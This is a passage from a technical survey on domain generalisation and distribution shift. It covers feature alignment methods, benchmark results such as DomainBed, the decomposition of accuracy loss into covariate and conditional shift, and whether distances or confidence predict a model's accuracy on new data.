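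Label proportions differ this much in standard benchmarks. PACS contains pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. In *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021) measured the total variation between the label proportions of each pair of styles. It ranged from 0.11 for art and photographs to 0.37 for photographs and sketches. A model with exactly aligned features and 3% error on photographs would therefore get at least 34% of sketches wrong. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained an ordinary ERM model without any sketches, and it got only 20.9% of them wrong.

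Neither lower bound applies to the colour-and-shape example, where the label proportions are equal. The danger there is that the network discards shape, which raises the joint error λ. Sicilia and colleagues cite a result by Johansson and colleagues that λ can rise whenever a representation loses information. They add that nobody knows how much it rises in practice.

### Aligning sources when the target is unseen

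In domain generalisation, developers have no target data to align, so they align the source domains with one another. A DANN discriminator then has one output for each source, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct source.

The standard bound gives no reason to do this, because it contains the distance from source to target and not the distances between sources. Sicilia and colleagues adapt a bound by Albuquerque and colleagues that contains both. For sources P₁, …, P_k, weights φᵢ that add up to 1, and a set O of reference distributions, such as all mixtures of the sources,

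ε_T(h) ≤ Σ φᵢ εᵢ(h) + ½ min over R in O of d(R, T) + ½ max over i, j of d(Pᵢ, Pⱼ) + Σ φᵢ λᵢ.

Here d is the HΔH-divergence and λᵢ is the joint error for source i and the target. Aligning the sources reduces the third term but can increase the second. Sicilia and colleagues use a set O that is larger than the set of mixtures. It contains all distributions that are no further from any source than the two most distant sources are from each other. Aligning the sources can also shrink O, so a target that was inside it may end up outside.

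Their remedy is to alter some training images so that the discriminator can identify each image's source more easily, while keeping the task classifier's output nearly unchanged. This keeps the sources varied during alignment, and they report that it improves accuracy.

Aligning the sources may also achieve little if they are already close together. In the colour-and-shape example, shape and colour agree on 70% of images in one source and 65% in the other, so the total variation distance between their inputs is only 0.05, while the target is 0.375 away from the pooled sources.

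### What happened on the benchmarks

When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed in 2020, published results were hard to compare because each paper used its own networks and its own way of choosing settings. DomainBed tested nine training methods with the same procedure on seven data sets: Colored MNIST, Rotated MNIST, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. Each domain was the target in turn, with the others as sources. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings for each method and target and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

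They chose among the 20 settings in three ways. The first took the setting with the highest accuracy on held-back source data. The second left out each source in turn and took the setting that did best on the missing source. The third used labelled target data, which a real user would not have, to show what better selection might achieve. The table gives accuracy averaged over the seven data sets. C-DANN is a version of DANN that aligns each class separately.

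| Method | Chosen on source data | Chosen by leaving out a source | Chosen on target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point under any of the three rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not claim to have refuted earlier work. Their ERM baseline was stronger than most, partly because they used a larger network and randomly altered the training images. They acknowledged that other methods might also gain from these changes.

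On Colored MNIST, ERM scored 52.0% when chosen on source data, and the four alignment methods scored between 51.5% and 51.9%. With only the two bits, ERM should predict from colour when the domain with reversed colours is the target, and get 10% right. When that domain is one of the sources, colour is a less reliable guide on average than shape, so ERM should predict from shape and get 75% right. The average over the three targets is 53%, close to the actual scores.

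When the reversed domain is the target, choosing settings on source data rules out the better ones, because colour predicts the source labels better than shape does, and a setting that made the network use shape would score lower. When settings were chosen on target data instead, MMD rose to 63.4% and C-DANN to 62.0%, compared with 58.5% for ERM.

Alignment sometimes narrows the gap in accuracy between familiar and new domains without improving accuracy on the new ones. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (Sener and Koltun, 2023) compares CORAL and ERM on nine *WILDS* tasks. CORAL had the smaller gap on seven of them, but ERM did better on the new domains, also on seven. On a code completion task, CORAL's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 65.9% and ERM's from 75.4% to 67.9%. CORAL's drop was smaller mainly because its accuracy on the familiar domains was lower to begin with. On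 the tumour data, CORAL did badly on both measures, with 59.5% accuracy at the new hospital against 70.3% for ERM.

Sener and Koltun suspected that the penalty was interfering with ordinary training. They changed the procedure to reduce the penalty only through updates close to ERM's, and required the updates to stay closer as training went on. With this change, CORAL reached 75.2% at the new hospital. It beat ERM on new domains in five of the seven tasks they tested, while standard CORAL beat ERM in only one. This is some evidence that alignment can help when it doesn't damage the fit to the sources. But as they acknowledge, the approach makes no sense when low source error depends on a feature that fails elsewhere. In the colour-and-shape example, it would keep the network relying on colour.

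DomainBed's scores are now six years old, but more recent comparisons show similar results for the older alignment methods. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores across PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and TerraIncognita of 68.9% for ERM, 70.3% for CORAL, 68.7% for DANN, 67.9% for C-DANN, 67.7% for MMD and 73.0% for the paper's own method, RC-Align. Its ERM scores match those in Sener and Koltun's paper to the decimal on all four data sets, so the baselines probably come from older runs.

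The choice of network may matter more than alignment. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (Niv and Rabin, 2025) studied data in the form of graphs, such as the grammatical structure of sentences. Older graph networks pass information only between neighbouring nodes, while graph transformers can relate any node to any other. Transformers, and hybrids of the two designs, generally did better on new domains than the older networks, even without a special training method. The pattern is similar for images. On TerraIncognita, DomainBed's alignment methods scored between 46.4% and 49.3%, against 47.2% for ERM. CLIPood later reached 58.5%, though the two studies may differ in other ways.

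### Aligning each class separately

The lower bounds apply to methods that align features without separating the classes. Class-conditional alignment compares positives with positives across domains, and negatives with negatives, so a change in label proportions does no harm. In the clinic example, patients with flu cough equally often in summer and winter, as do patients without it, so the penalty on coughing is already zero. The method needs labels in every domain it aligns, and these are available when all the domains are sources.

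Aligning the sources within each class can also detect the unreliable feature in the colour-and-shape example. Each colour makes up half of both sources, so ordinary alignment gives colour a penalty of zero. Within a class, colour matches the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, a total variation of 0.1, while shape has a distance of zero. If this distance is the penalty, with weight α, the colour classifier's total loss is 0.15 + 0.1α and the shape classifier's is 0.25, so training favours shape once α exceeds 1. Choosing α by source accuracy would favour colour again, which may be why C-DANN did better than ERM on Colored MNIST only when the choice was made using target data.

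Yeom and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two kinds of change. Let π(c) be the share of class c, R_{S,c} the source loss on that class, and W₁ the Wasserstein distance between the source and target features of that class. Then

R_T ≤ R_S + Σ_c |π_T(c) − π_S(c)| R_{S,c} + L Σ_c π_T(c) W₁(P_{S,c}, P_{T,c}).

The first sum is the part of the bound due to the change in class proportions, or prior shift, and the second is the part due to the change in what each class looks like. The bound holds when the loss is limited in size and changes by at most L per unit of distance between features.

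Both parts work well on the small examples. At the clinic, only the proportions change. For the classifier that always predicts "no flu", the bound is 0.05 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.30, which equals its winter error. For the cough classifier, it is 0.105 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.18, against a true error of 0.13. The bound correctly favours the cough classifier, although its summer error is higher. In the colour-and-shape example, if we count the two values of a bit as one unit apart, L is 1. The bound is then 0.15 + 0.75 = 0.90 for the colour classifier and 0.25 for the shape classifier, both equal to the true errors. But as before, computing the 0.75 requires target labels.

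Yeom and colleagues replace the Wasserstein term with a loss they can train on. This alignment loss pulls each image's features towards the average for its class in the other sources. They prove that the Wasserstein term is at most the sum of this loss, the spread of the features within classes, and the diameter of the feature space. This is weak support for the method, because the inequality holds whatever the alignment loss is: two distributions can never be further apart than the diameter of the space that contains them.

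The experiments are better evidence. RC-Align combines the alignment loss with two other techniques. One repeatedly holds out a source and adjusts the model so that training on the remaining sources helps with the held-out one, and the other trains on blends of features. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, ERM scored 77.5%. Adding the class-wise alignment loss alone raised this to 79.6%, and the full method scored 81.0%. During training on the same data, the alignment loss on the target correlated at 0.69 with the gap between target and source error, but the measurements came from every tenth step of the same few training runs, so they are far from independent.

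### Measuring transferability instead

Zhang and colleagues drop the requirement that the features have the same distribution. They call a source transferable to a target if every classifier that is nearly the best on the source is also nearly the best on the target. Let Γ be a set of classifiers, usually those close to the best source error, and let ε_S* and ε_T* be the lowest source and target errors in Γ. The transfer measure is

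T_Γ(S‖T) = sup over h in Γ of {[ε_T(h) − ε_T*] − [ε_S(h) − ε_S*]}.

It is the largest amount by which a classifier can fall further behind the best on the target than it does on the source. It follows at once that, for every h in Γ,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_T* − ε_S* + T_Γ(S‖T).

Very different domains can have a small transfer measure. In an example from the paper, inputs lie on a line, and the label is positive to the left of zero and negative to the right. 10% of source inputs are labelled positive, against 90% of target inputs, so the total variation distance is 0.8. A cut-off at zero classifies every input correctly in both domains, and a cut-off near zero is almost always right. Aligning the features exactly would force the source and target errors to add up to at least 0.8.

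In the colour-and-shape example, let Γ contain every classifier within 10 percentage points of the lowest source error. The colour classifier has the lowest source error, but its target error is 65 points higher than that of the shape classifier, which has the lowest target error in Γ. The transfer measure is therefore 0.65, and the bound for the colour classifier is 0.15 + 0.25 − 0.15 + 0.65 = 0.90, which equals its true target error. Like the class-wise bound, this bound requires target labels.

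No one can check every good classifier that a neural network could represent, so Zhang and colleagues search for a counterexample. They keep the features fixed and shift the final classifier's weights, within a set distance, to maximise the performance gap between the best and worst domains. A large gap is evidence that the features are not transferable, but failing to find one does not show that the features are transferable.

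Many methods showed large gaps. In one test of DANN, source accuracy fell by about 2% and target accuracy by about 10%. On PACS, Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains, lost over 30% of its target accuracy while its source accuracy barely changed. ERM also did poorly. CORAL held up better, so matching means and covariances may help by making the result less sensitive to the exact choice of classifier.

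Zhang and colleagues also trained features to resist this search, using only the sources. Accuracy was comparable to CORAL's on the data sets where CORAL did well, and it was also good on Office-Home and a large set of satellite images, where CORAL's was not. Training was slow because each step usually needed 20 or 30 rounds of searching. On those two data sets, they also had to start from models trained by other methods. Their guarantee for the target also assumes that its features are distributed like a mixture of the sources' features, which may not be true of a new hospital with its own tissue stain.

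## Splitting an accuracy loss into its causes

Shrinking the distance between domains doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Another approach is to work out how much each change in the data contributed to the rise in error. This requires labelled data from the target domain, so it can't predict a failure, but it can help the owner of a failing model decide what to fix.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y), P(Y|X) and the joint distribution. The tests use similar statistics so that users can compare the sizes of the changes. But the largest change may be harmless, like the hospital's watermark, so explaining an accuracy loss also requires taking the rise in error into account.

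### Changing one factor at a time

A fixed classifier's error depends on the input distribution, P(X), and the labelling rule, P(Y|X). One can therefore go from the source to the target in two steps, changing one and then the other. The table gives the error for each combination of the two in the colour-and-shape example.

| Inputs | Labelling rule | Colour classifier's error | Shape classifier's error |
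|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Source | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Target | Source | 25.9% | 47.4% |
| Source | Target | 82.0% | 51.8% |
| Target | Target | 90.0% | 25.0% |

Shape and colour disagree in 70% of target inputs. Under the source's labelling rule, the colour classifier in the second row gets 34.6% of those inputs wrong and 5.6% of the others, so its error is 0.7 × 0.346 + 0.3 × 0.056 = 0.259.

The colour classifier's error rises by 75 points. If we change the inputs first, 11 points of the rise come from the inputs and 64 from the labelling rule. If we change the rule first, 8 points come from the inputs and 67 from the rule. The data give no reason to prefer either order, but in both, most of the rise comes from the rule.

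For the shape classifier, the two orders give opposite answers. If the inputs change first, the new inputs appear to add 22 points to the accuracy loss and the new rule to remove 22. If the rule changes first, the new rule appears to add 27 points and the new inputs to remove 27.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, average over the orders. They borrow the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among the members. Here the members are the distributions that might have changed. Let V(C) be the change in error when only the distributions in the set C take their target form. A distribution's share is the average amount by which V rises when that distribution joins the set, over all orders of joining. With two factors, the shares are

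share of P(X) = ½ [V(X) + V(both) − V(Y|X)],

share of P(Y|X) = ½ [V(Y|X) + V(both) − V(X)].

The colour classifier's 75-point loss splits into 9.5 points for the change in inputs and 65.5 for the change in the rule. The shares always add up to the total change, and a distribution that didn't change gets a share of zero. But each share is an average, so it can be small even when the effects behind it are large. The shape classifier's shares are only −2 and +2 points because large effects cancel out.

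### The choice of factors

Much of this trouble comes from splitting the data into P(X) and P(Y|X). In the colour-and-shape example, the domains differ only in how often colour matches the label. If we use P(Y), P(shape|Y) and P(colour|Y) as the factors, P(colour|Y) accounts for all 75 points of lost accuracy, whatever order we change the factors in. For the shape classifier, every factor's contribution is zero.

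The same problem arises in the flu clinic example. The error of the classifier that always predicts "no flu" rises by 25 points from summer to winter. Factoring the joint distribution into P(Y) and P(X|Y) attributes the whole rise to the higher share of patients with flu. Factoring it into P(X) and P(Y|X) attributes about 8.5 points to the inputs and 16.5 to the labelling rule. Both splits are correct, but only the first is much use to the clinic, because flu causes coughing exactly as it did before.

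Zhang and colleagues therefore ask the user for a causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which others, and this graph determines the factors. They point out that data alone generally can't reveal the graph, so the attribution is only as good as the user's knowledge of how the data arose.

Given the right graph, the method passed a test on coloured digits whose source domain had the same proportions as the pooled source in our example. When only the link between colour and label changed, the method attributed all of an ERM network's loss to that link. It attributed almost no loss to the link for a second network, which was trained to do well on its worst group and made little use of colour.

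Splitting the loss among the factors also differs from splitting a distance between the domains, as an earlier method by Budhathoki and colleagues does with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose a model predicts Y as a multiple of X, and the multiple is correct in both domains. If the average of X shifts between domains, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, but the model's average squared error stays the same. The Shapley share of the loss for P(X) is therefore zero, which is correct.

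To estimate V, Zhang and colleagues reweight labelled source examples by the ratio of the target's probability to the source's, which they obtain from classifiers trained to tell the domains apart. These ratios are finite only if everything that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.

A test of this method used a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on hospitals in the South. Many older patients were deliberately left out of the training data, so part of the cause was known. Using 250 patients from the South, the method attributed 0.0108 of the 0.0366 rise in Brier score to age. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Adding older Midwestern patients to the training data then cut the rise by 36.6%.

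That is encouraging, but 250 patients is a small sample for this method. In a simple simulation with 1,000 examples, the estimated share of the loss due to the labelling rule was typically off by about 0.18, when the true share was 0.17. With 50,000 examples, it was typically off by about 0.04.

### Comparing domains on the inputs they share

Computing the two-step split requires knowing how often the classifier would be wrong on target inputs under the source's labelling rule. If the source contains no night-time photographs, it has no labelling rule for them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two domains' labelling rules only on inputs that both domains contain.

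Let p and q be the probabilities of an input in the source and the target. The shared distribution C gives each input a probability

c(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high where both p and q are high, and zero where either is zero. Write r_S(x) and r_T(x) for the classifier's expected loss on input x under the source's rule and the target's rule. The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

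- **Source inputs to shared inputs:** E_C[r_S] − E_P[r_S]. It is large when the inputs common to both domains are harder than the typical source input.
- **Source rule to target rule:** E_C[r_T − r_S]. It measures the effect of conditional shift on the shared inputs.
- **Shared inputs to target inputs:** E_Q[r_T] − E_C[r_T]. It is large when the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

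For the colour classifier, the differences are 5.6, 65.5 and 3.9 points. The two input terms add up to 9.5, so the result is almost the same as with Shapley values.

Nobody can draw examples from C directly, but it is easy to reweight the examples one has:

1. Train a domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs, as for the proxy A-distance, and let π(x) be its estimated probability that x came from the target.
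2. Give each source example the weight π(x) and each target example the weight 1 − π(x). Inputs that clearly belong to one domain get a weight near zero.
3. Take the weighted average loss on the source examples to estimate E_C[r_S], and on the target examples to estimate E_C[r_T].
4. Take the ordinary average losses in the two domains, and subtract neighbouring quantities.

Only the first difference can be estimated without target labels. The other two contain r_T, and we need the correct label to tell whether the classifier is wrong about a target input. Cai and colleagues assume the user has enough labelled target data to evaluate a model but not enough to train a new one.

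They tested the method on census data, where the model predicts whether a person has a job. They created each problem deliberately, so they knew the right diagnosis. The table gives the three differences in percentage points, with bootstrap standard errors between 0.3 and 1.0.

| Training data and target | Source to shared inputs | Rule | Shared to target inputs | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
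| West Virginia to Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Only people up to 25, to all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Train on all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, to all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the training data | 69% to 80% |

In the first case, people in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment. Without the education column, two people with identical records had different chances of having a job depending on their state, so the missing feature appeared as a conditional shift. A real user would see only the 6.3 points and have to guess which feature was missing.

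In all three cases, the method separated the loss caused by a change in the labelling rule from the loss caused by a change in the inputs. It is less reliable for choosing a remedy when the inputs have changed. In the last case, the largest term was the one normally taken as a reason to collect new data, yet reweighting the old data was enough. Cai and colleagues accept that the division between the two input terms is somewhat arbitrary, so it seems safest to add them together.

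The same decomposition shows one way alignment training can fail. Cai and colleagues applied it to satellite images, using those from before 2013 as the source and those from 2016 onwards as the target. They split the accuracy loss using each network's own features instead of the raw images.

| Training method | Source to shared features | Rule | Shared to target features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
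| ERM | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 7.4 |
| DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |

DANN removed most of the loss due to changed features, as intended. But the relation between its features and the labels became less stable, and the network was no more accurate on the target domain than the ERM network. Both networks used the same photographs and labels, so whether a loss counts as covariate shift or conditional shift depends on the representation.

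Galstyan and colleagues, who tested models by refitting the classifier on fixed features, also found that the main cause of error varied with the training method, the data set and the length of training. On coloured digits, most methods made the features similar across the training domains, but this similarity did not extend to the new domain. On the tumour images, features that were more similar across domains were worse for the new hospital.

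The decomposition fails when the domains share no inputs, because C doesn't exist. The watermark would cause this, unless the features left it out. If the overlap is small, the estimates depend on a few unusual examples. Cai and colleagues exclude this case from their statistical guarantees by assuming that π(x) stays away from 0 and 1. The method also works only for average losses, so it can't split a fall in macro F1, the score that *WILDS* uses for camera traps.

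### How often the labelling rule is to blame

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this decomposition to tabular data about people and traffic. Three of their five data sets came from the US census and covered income, public health insurance and moving house. The other two covered road accidents and taxi journeys. Most of the shifts were between places, such as two states. For each pair of domains, they trained a strong tree-based model on the source and decomposed its loss of accuracy on the target.

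Among 169 pairs with an accuracy loss of more than 8 points, they report that conditional shift accounted for over half the loss in 87.2% of cases, though their introduction puts the share at 80%. The table shows the seven pairs they chose for closer study. Its last column gives the R² of a straight-line fit between source and target accuracy across 22 training methods with 200 settings each.

| Task and shift | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
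|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

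Liu and colleagues created the last pair artificially, by resampling Californians by age, because they found so few natural cases of covariate shift. A model's source accuracy predicted its target accuracy well in the two cases where covariate shift dominated, but much less well in the others.

These results don't show that conditional shift is the usual cause of failure. The 87.2% applies only to large losses, and three of the five data sets come from the same census. Liu and colleagues expect images and text to behave differently. A photograph usually contains most of what determines its label, while a census record leaves out local wages, prices and much else that affects income.

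The little evidence on images fits this view. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers at each of the five hospitals in the tumour data, using features from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. They then tested each classifier at the other four hospitals. Their method attributed most of the accuracy loss to a change in P(X).

Newer work on tabular data has the same emphasis. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) studies 7,650 shifts between places and warns that under conditional shift, the source data may reveal little about the target domain. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses the decomposition to diagnose TabPFN v2, a model pretrained for tabular data.

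### Diversity shift and correlation shift

For image benchmarks, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, use a different division. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the domains, such as a drawing style that is new in the target. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different relation to the label, like colour in the coloured digits. For features z that don't themselves determine the label, the two measures are

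D_div = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over the z that occur in only one domain,

D_cor = ½ Σ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over the z that occur in both.

Diversity shift and correlation shift each range from 0 to 1. In the colour-and-shape example, with colour as z, both colours occur in both domains, so the diversity shift is 0. The correlation shift is 0.75, the same as the total variation distance for colour and label together.

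To estimate the measures, Ye and colleagues train a network to predict which domain an image and its label came from, then estimate how the network's features are distributed in each domain. This method therefore needs target labels too. They compare the estimates with two ordinary distances on three target domains of coloured digits.

| Target | Wasserstein | MMD | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
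|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the source | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Colours reversed | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| A new colour added | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

The ordinary distances barely moved when the colours were reversed.

Among the benchmarks, PACS, Office-Home, TerraIncognita and the tumour data showed mainly diversity shift. Coloured digits, celebrity faces and NICO (animals and vehicles in different settings) showed mainly correlation shift. The tumour result agrees with the attribution to P(X), but also casts some doubt on it, because the reweighting that produced the attribution may not be valid if the hospitals' images have features that don't overlap. The two studies used different features, so this isn't certain.

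Ye and colleagues then compared 16 training methods and found none that consistently beat ERM on both groups of benchmarks. They suggest that the methods look no better than ERM on average because each may help with only one kind of shift. The evidence for this is weak. Their ranking gives a method a point for each data set on which it beats ERM by more than ERM's standard error, however small the gain. Training with an MMD penalty tied for first place on diversity shift with three such wins, the largest by half a percentage point. It also did 4.3 percentage points worse than ERM on TerraIncognita, and its average was below ERM's.

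*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still finds the division useful, and describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift. The formulas don't quite support that description. If night-time photographs make up 1% of the source but 30% of the target, covariate shift alone can raise the error a lot. Yet both measures are zero, because night scenes occur in both domains and have the same relation to the label in each.

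### From the cause to a remedy

If the labelling rule is the same in both domains, one can retrain the model with each source example weighted by q(x)/p(x), so that the training data resemble the target. This needs only unlabelled inputs from the target, and it worked when the census sample had too many young people. Inputs that the source lacks require new data.

Under conditional shift, reweighting the inputs can make the problem worse. In the colour-and-shape example, reweighting would increase colour's lead over shape on the training data from 10 points to more than 21, and the retrained model would still misclassify 90% of the target data.

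The most direct remedy for conditional shift is labelled target data. Liu and colleagues found that even a small labelled sample from the target was valuable for choosing between models. To decide where to look for more, they describe fitting one model to each domain on the shared inputs, then using a small decision tree to find where the models' predictions differ most. Between California and Puerto Rico, the differences were large for people with degrees who worked in business or education.

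Another option is to add features, such as education in the employment example. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* converts each record into text and runs it through a language model, which lets the researchers add written information about the place to make up for missing columns.

Without target labels or new features, one needs a stronger assumption about what changed. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where such an assumption is reasonable. Suppose two hospitals supply clinical notes for training a model to detect mentions of drug abuse, and one of them picks notes likely to contain such mentions. The model can learn to recognise that hospital from its abbreviations and predict drug abuse more often there. Once the hospital stops selecting notes this way, the model predicts too many cases.

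Tan and colleagues built a toolkit that varies the strength of this link between source and label, and used it to compare 19 training methods. ERM was vulnerable to the link, and simply removing it from the training data, by making the label equally common in each source, remained a strong baseline. This requires knowing which source each training example came from, but no target labels. Balancing would also work on the coloured digits. If each colour appeared equally often with each label in the training data, predicting from colour would be right only half the time, and ERM would learn to use shape, but someone would first have to suspect that colour was the problem.

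## Whether measured distances predict accuracy loss

Splitting an accuracy loss into its causes requires labelled target data, which few people have when they first consider using a model somewhere new. A hospital considering buying a tumour detector can quickly collect thousands of its own tissue images, but a pathologist needs far longer to label them. If the distance between those images and the training images predicted the accuracy loss, the hospital could decide whether to trust the model before labelling any of them.

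Ben-David's bound only limits how high the target error can be, and the limit is often too high to be informative, so there is no theoretical guarantee that measured distances predict accuracy loss. A distance could still be a good rough predictor in practice, and several groups of researchers have tested whether it is.

### How the test works

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, used the following procedure for each trained model:

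1. Collect several labelled data sets that differ from the source, and measure how much accuracy the model loses on each.
2. Compute the distance from the source to each of these data sets. This step uses only the inputs, usually in the form of features from the model's second-last layer.
3. Fit a straight line that converts distance into lost accuracy.
4. Compute the distance to a new data set without using its labels, and use the line to predict the model's accuracy there.
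5. Compare the prediction with the true accuracy.

The average error in step 5 measures how well the distance predicts lost accuracy. Many studies use a weaker test, Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings, such as data sets ordered by distance and by lost accuracy. It is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

A distance can rank shifts roughly by accuracy loss and still predict losses that are far too large or too small. Guillory and colleagues found that distances based on a domain classifier correlated with accuracy loss on real-world shifts more strongly than Fréchet distance or MMD did, yet gave the worst predictions. They calculated the correlation from a line fitted to those same shifts, but made the predictions using a line fitted to other shifts.

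### Ranking targets and ranking models

A company with one model may want to know at which of several clinics the model will perform worst. A clinic choosing among several models wants to know which will perform best on its own patients. A distance that predicts one of these correctly may not predict the other.

| | Distance to clinic 1 | Accuracy lost at clinic 1 | Distance to clinic 2 | Accuracy lost at clinic 2 |
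|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 5 points | 2 | 10 points |
| Model B | 10 | 4 points | 20 | 8 points |

Each model loses more accuracy at the more distant clinic, so the distance ranks the clinics correctly. But at both clinics, model B's distance is ten times model A's, even though model B loses less accuracy. This can easily happen with Wasserstein or Fréchet distances, because they depend on the scale of each network's features. A distance computed on the raw images is the same for every model, so it can't rank them.

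A distance alone is not enough to rank models by their accuracy on the target. A model's target accuracy is its source accuracy minus the accuracy it loses, and a distance can help predict only the accuracy lost. A weak model that loses little can still be less accurate on the target than a strong model that loses a lot.

### Fréchet distance and MMD on unfamiliar shifts

The early results were encouraging. Guillory and colleagues cite Zilly and colleagues (2019) and Deng and Zheng (2021), who used Fréchet distance to predict accuracy. Their own experiments support the idea only when the shifts are synthetic, meaning a program has altered the images.

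They took 12 networks trained on ImageNet and fitted a separate line for each, using 11 kinds of corruption such as noise, fog and JPEG compression. They then predicted accuracy on eight other corruptions, mostly kinds of blur, and on six natural data sets. Three of these were new versions of the ImageNet test set, and the others contained video frames, sketches and other renditions. A final test used ImageNet-A, a set of photographs selected because an ImageNet classifier got them wrong. The table gives the average error in predicted accuracy, in percentage points.

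| Predictor | New corruptions | Natural data sets | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| Proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
| MMD | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |

On new corruptions, Fréchet distance predicted accuracy loss as well as any other method, but its average error tripled on the natural data sets. There, Fréchet distance and MMD still had half the error of assuming no loss, but using the network's own confidence as the estimate of its accuracy worked better. The proxy A-distance did worse than assuming no loss. On ImageNet-A it was off by more than 100 percentage points, which is possible only because a straight-line fit can predict accuracies below 0% or above 100%.

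The best predictor on natural data sets was the difference of confidences, which Guillory and colleagues proposed. A network's confidence is the probability it gives to its top answer. If that probability were always justified, average confidence on a data set would equal accuracy there, and nobody would need labels to estimate it. Networks are often overconfident, especially on unfamiliar data, so the method uses only the change:

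difference of confidences = average confidence on the source − average confidence on the target.

Suppose a network has 75% accuracy and 80% average confidence on the source, and 65% average confidence on the target. Using the target confidence as the estimate gives a predicted target accuracy of 65%. Subtracting the 15-point fall in confidence from the source accuracy gives 60%, which is correct if the network is as overconfident on the target as on the source. This subtraction was off by 7.2 points on the natural data sets. Using a fitted line to convert the fall in confidence into a predicted fall in accuracy, as for the distances, reduced the error to 5.0 points.

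The distances may have done so much worse on natural shifts because the line relating distance to accuracy loss changes. If adding fog moves the features a certain distance and lowers accuracy by 10 points, replacing photographs with sketches might move them equally far but lower accuracy by 30. Guillory and colleagues leave open whether the distances mainly capture synthetic changes or whether a line fitted to synthetic shifts doesn't fit natural ones.

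Their reverse experiment supports the second possibility, at least for Fréchet distance. When they fitted the lines on natural shifts and predicted accuracy on the two groups of corruptions, Fréchet distance was off by 5.6 and 4.5 points, and the difference of confidences by 7.0 and 9.6. So Fréchet distance can predict accuracy better than confidence when the line is fitted on suitable examples. But a user with an unlabelled data set may not know which past shifts it resembles.

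The same study supports the distinction between ranking targets and ranking models. When the researchers plotted all 12 networks together, Fréchet distance and MMD appeared to contain almost no information about accuracy loss, but the correlations were much stronger for ResNet-18 alone.

Accuracy predictions based on confidence were nearly always too high on natural shifts. For a network whose training included heavily altered images, the difference of confidences did no better than plain average confidence, probably because the corruptions used to fit the line resembled its training images. The difference of confidences was still off by 39 points on ImageNet-A, which is unsurprising because a classifier had already misclassified those images.

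### Predicting which of 12,000 networks will do well

In 2021 Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab examined the other task, ranking models, in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. They trained about 12,000 networks with ERM on rotated digits, PACS and VLCS, trying 100 random settings of hyperparameters such as learning rate and batch size for each combination of training domains. They used half of the target data to compute possible predictors of target error and the other half to measure that error. They then computed the rank correlation between each predictor and the error separately for each environment and averaged the results.

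They first tested Ben-David's theory. The joint error λ was small, so a single classifier on the networks' features could be accurate on both the source and the target. The bound was loose because the divergence was large. As with the hospital watermark, a classifier could easily tell the two domains apart, even when it used features from networks that did well on both.

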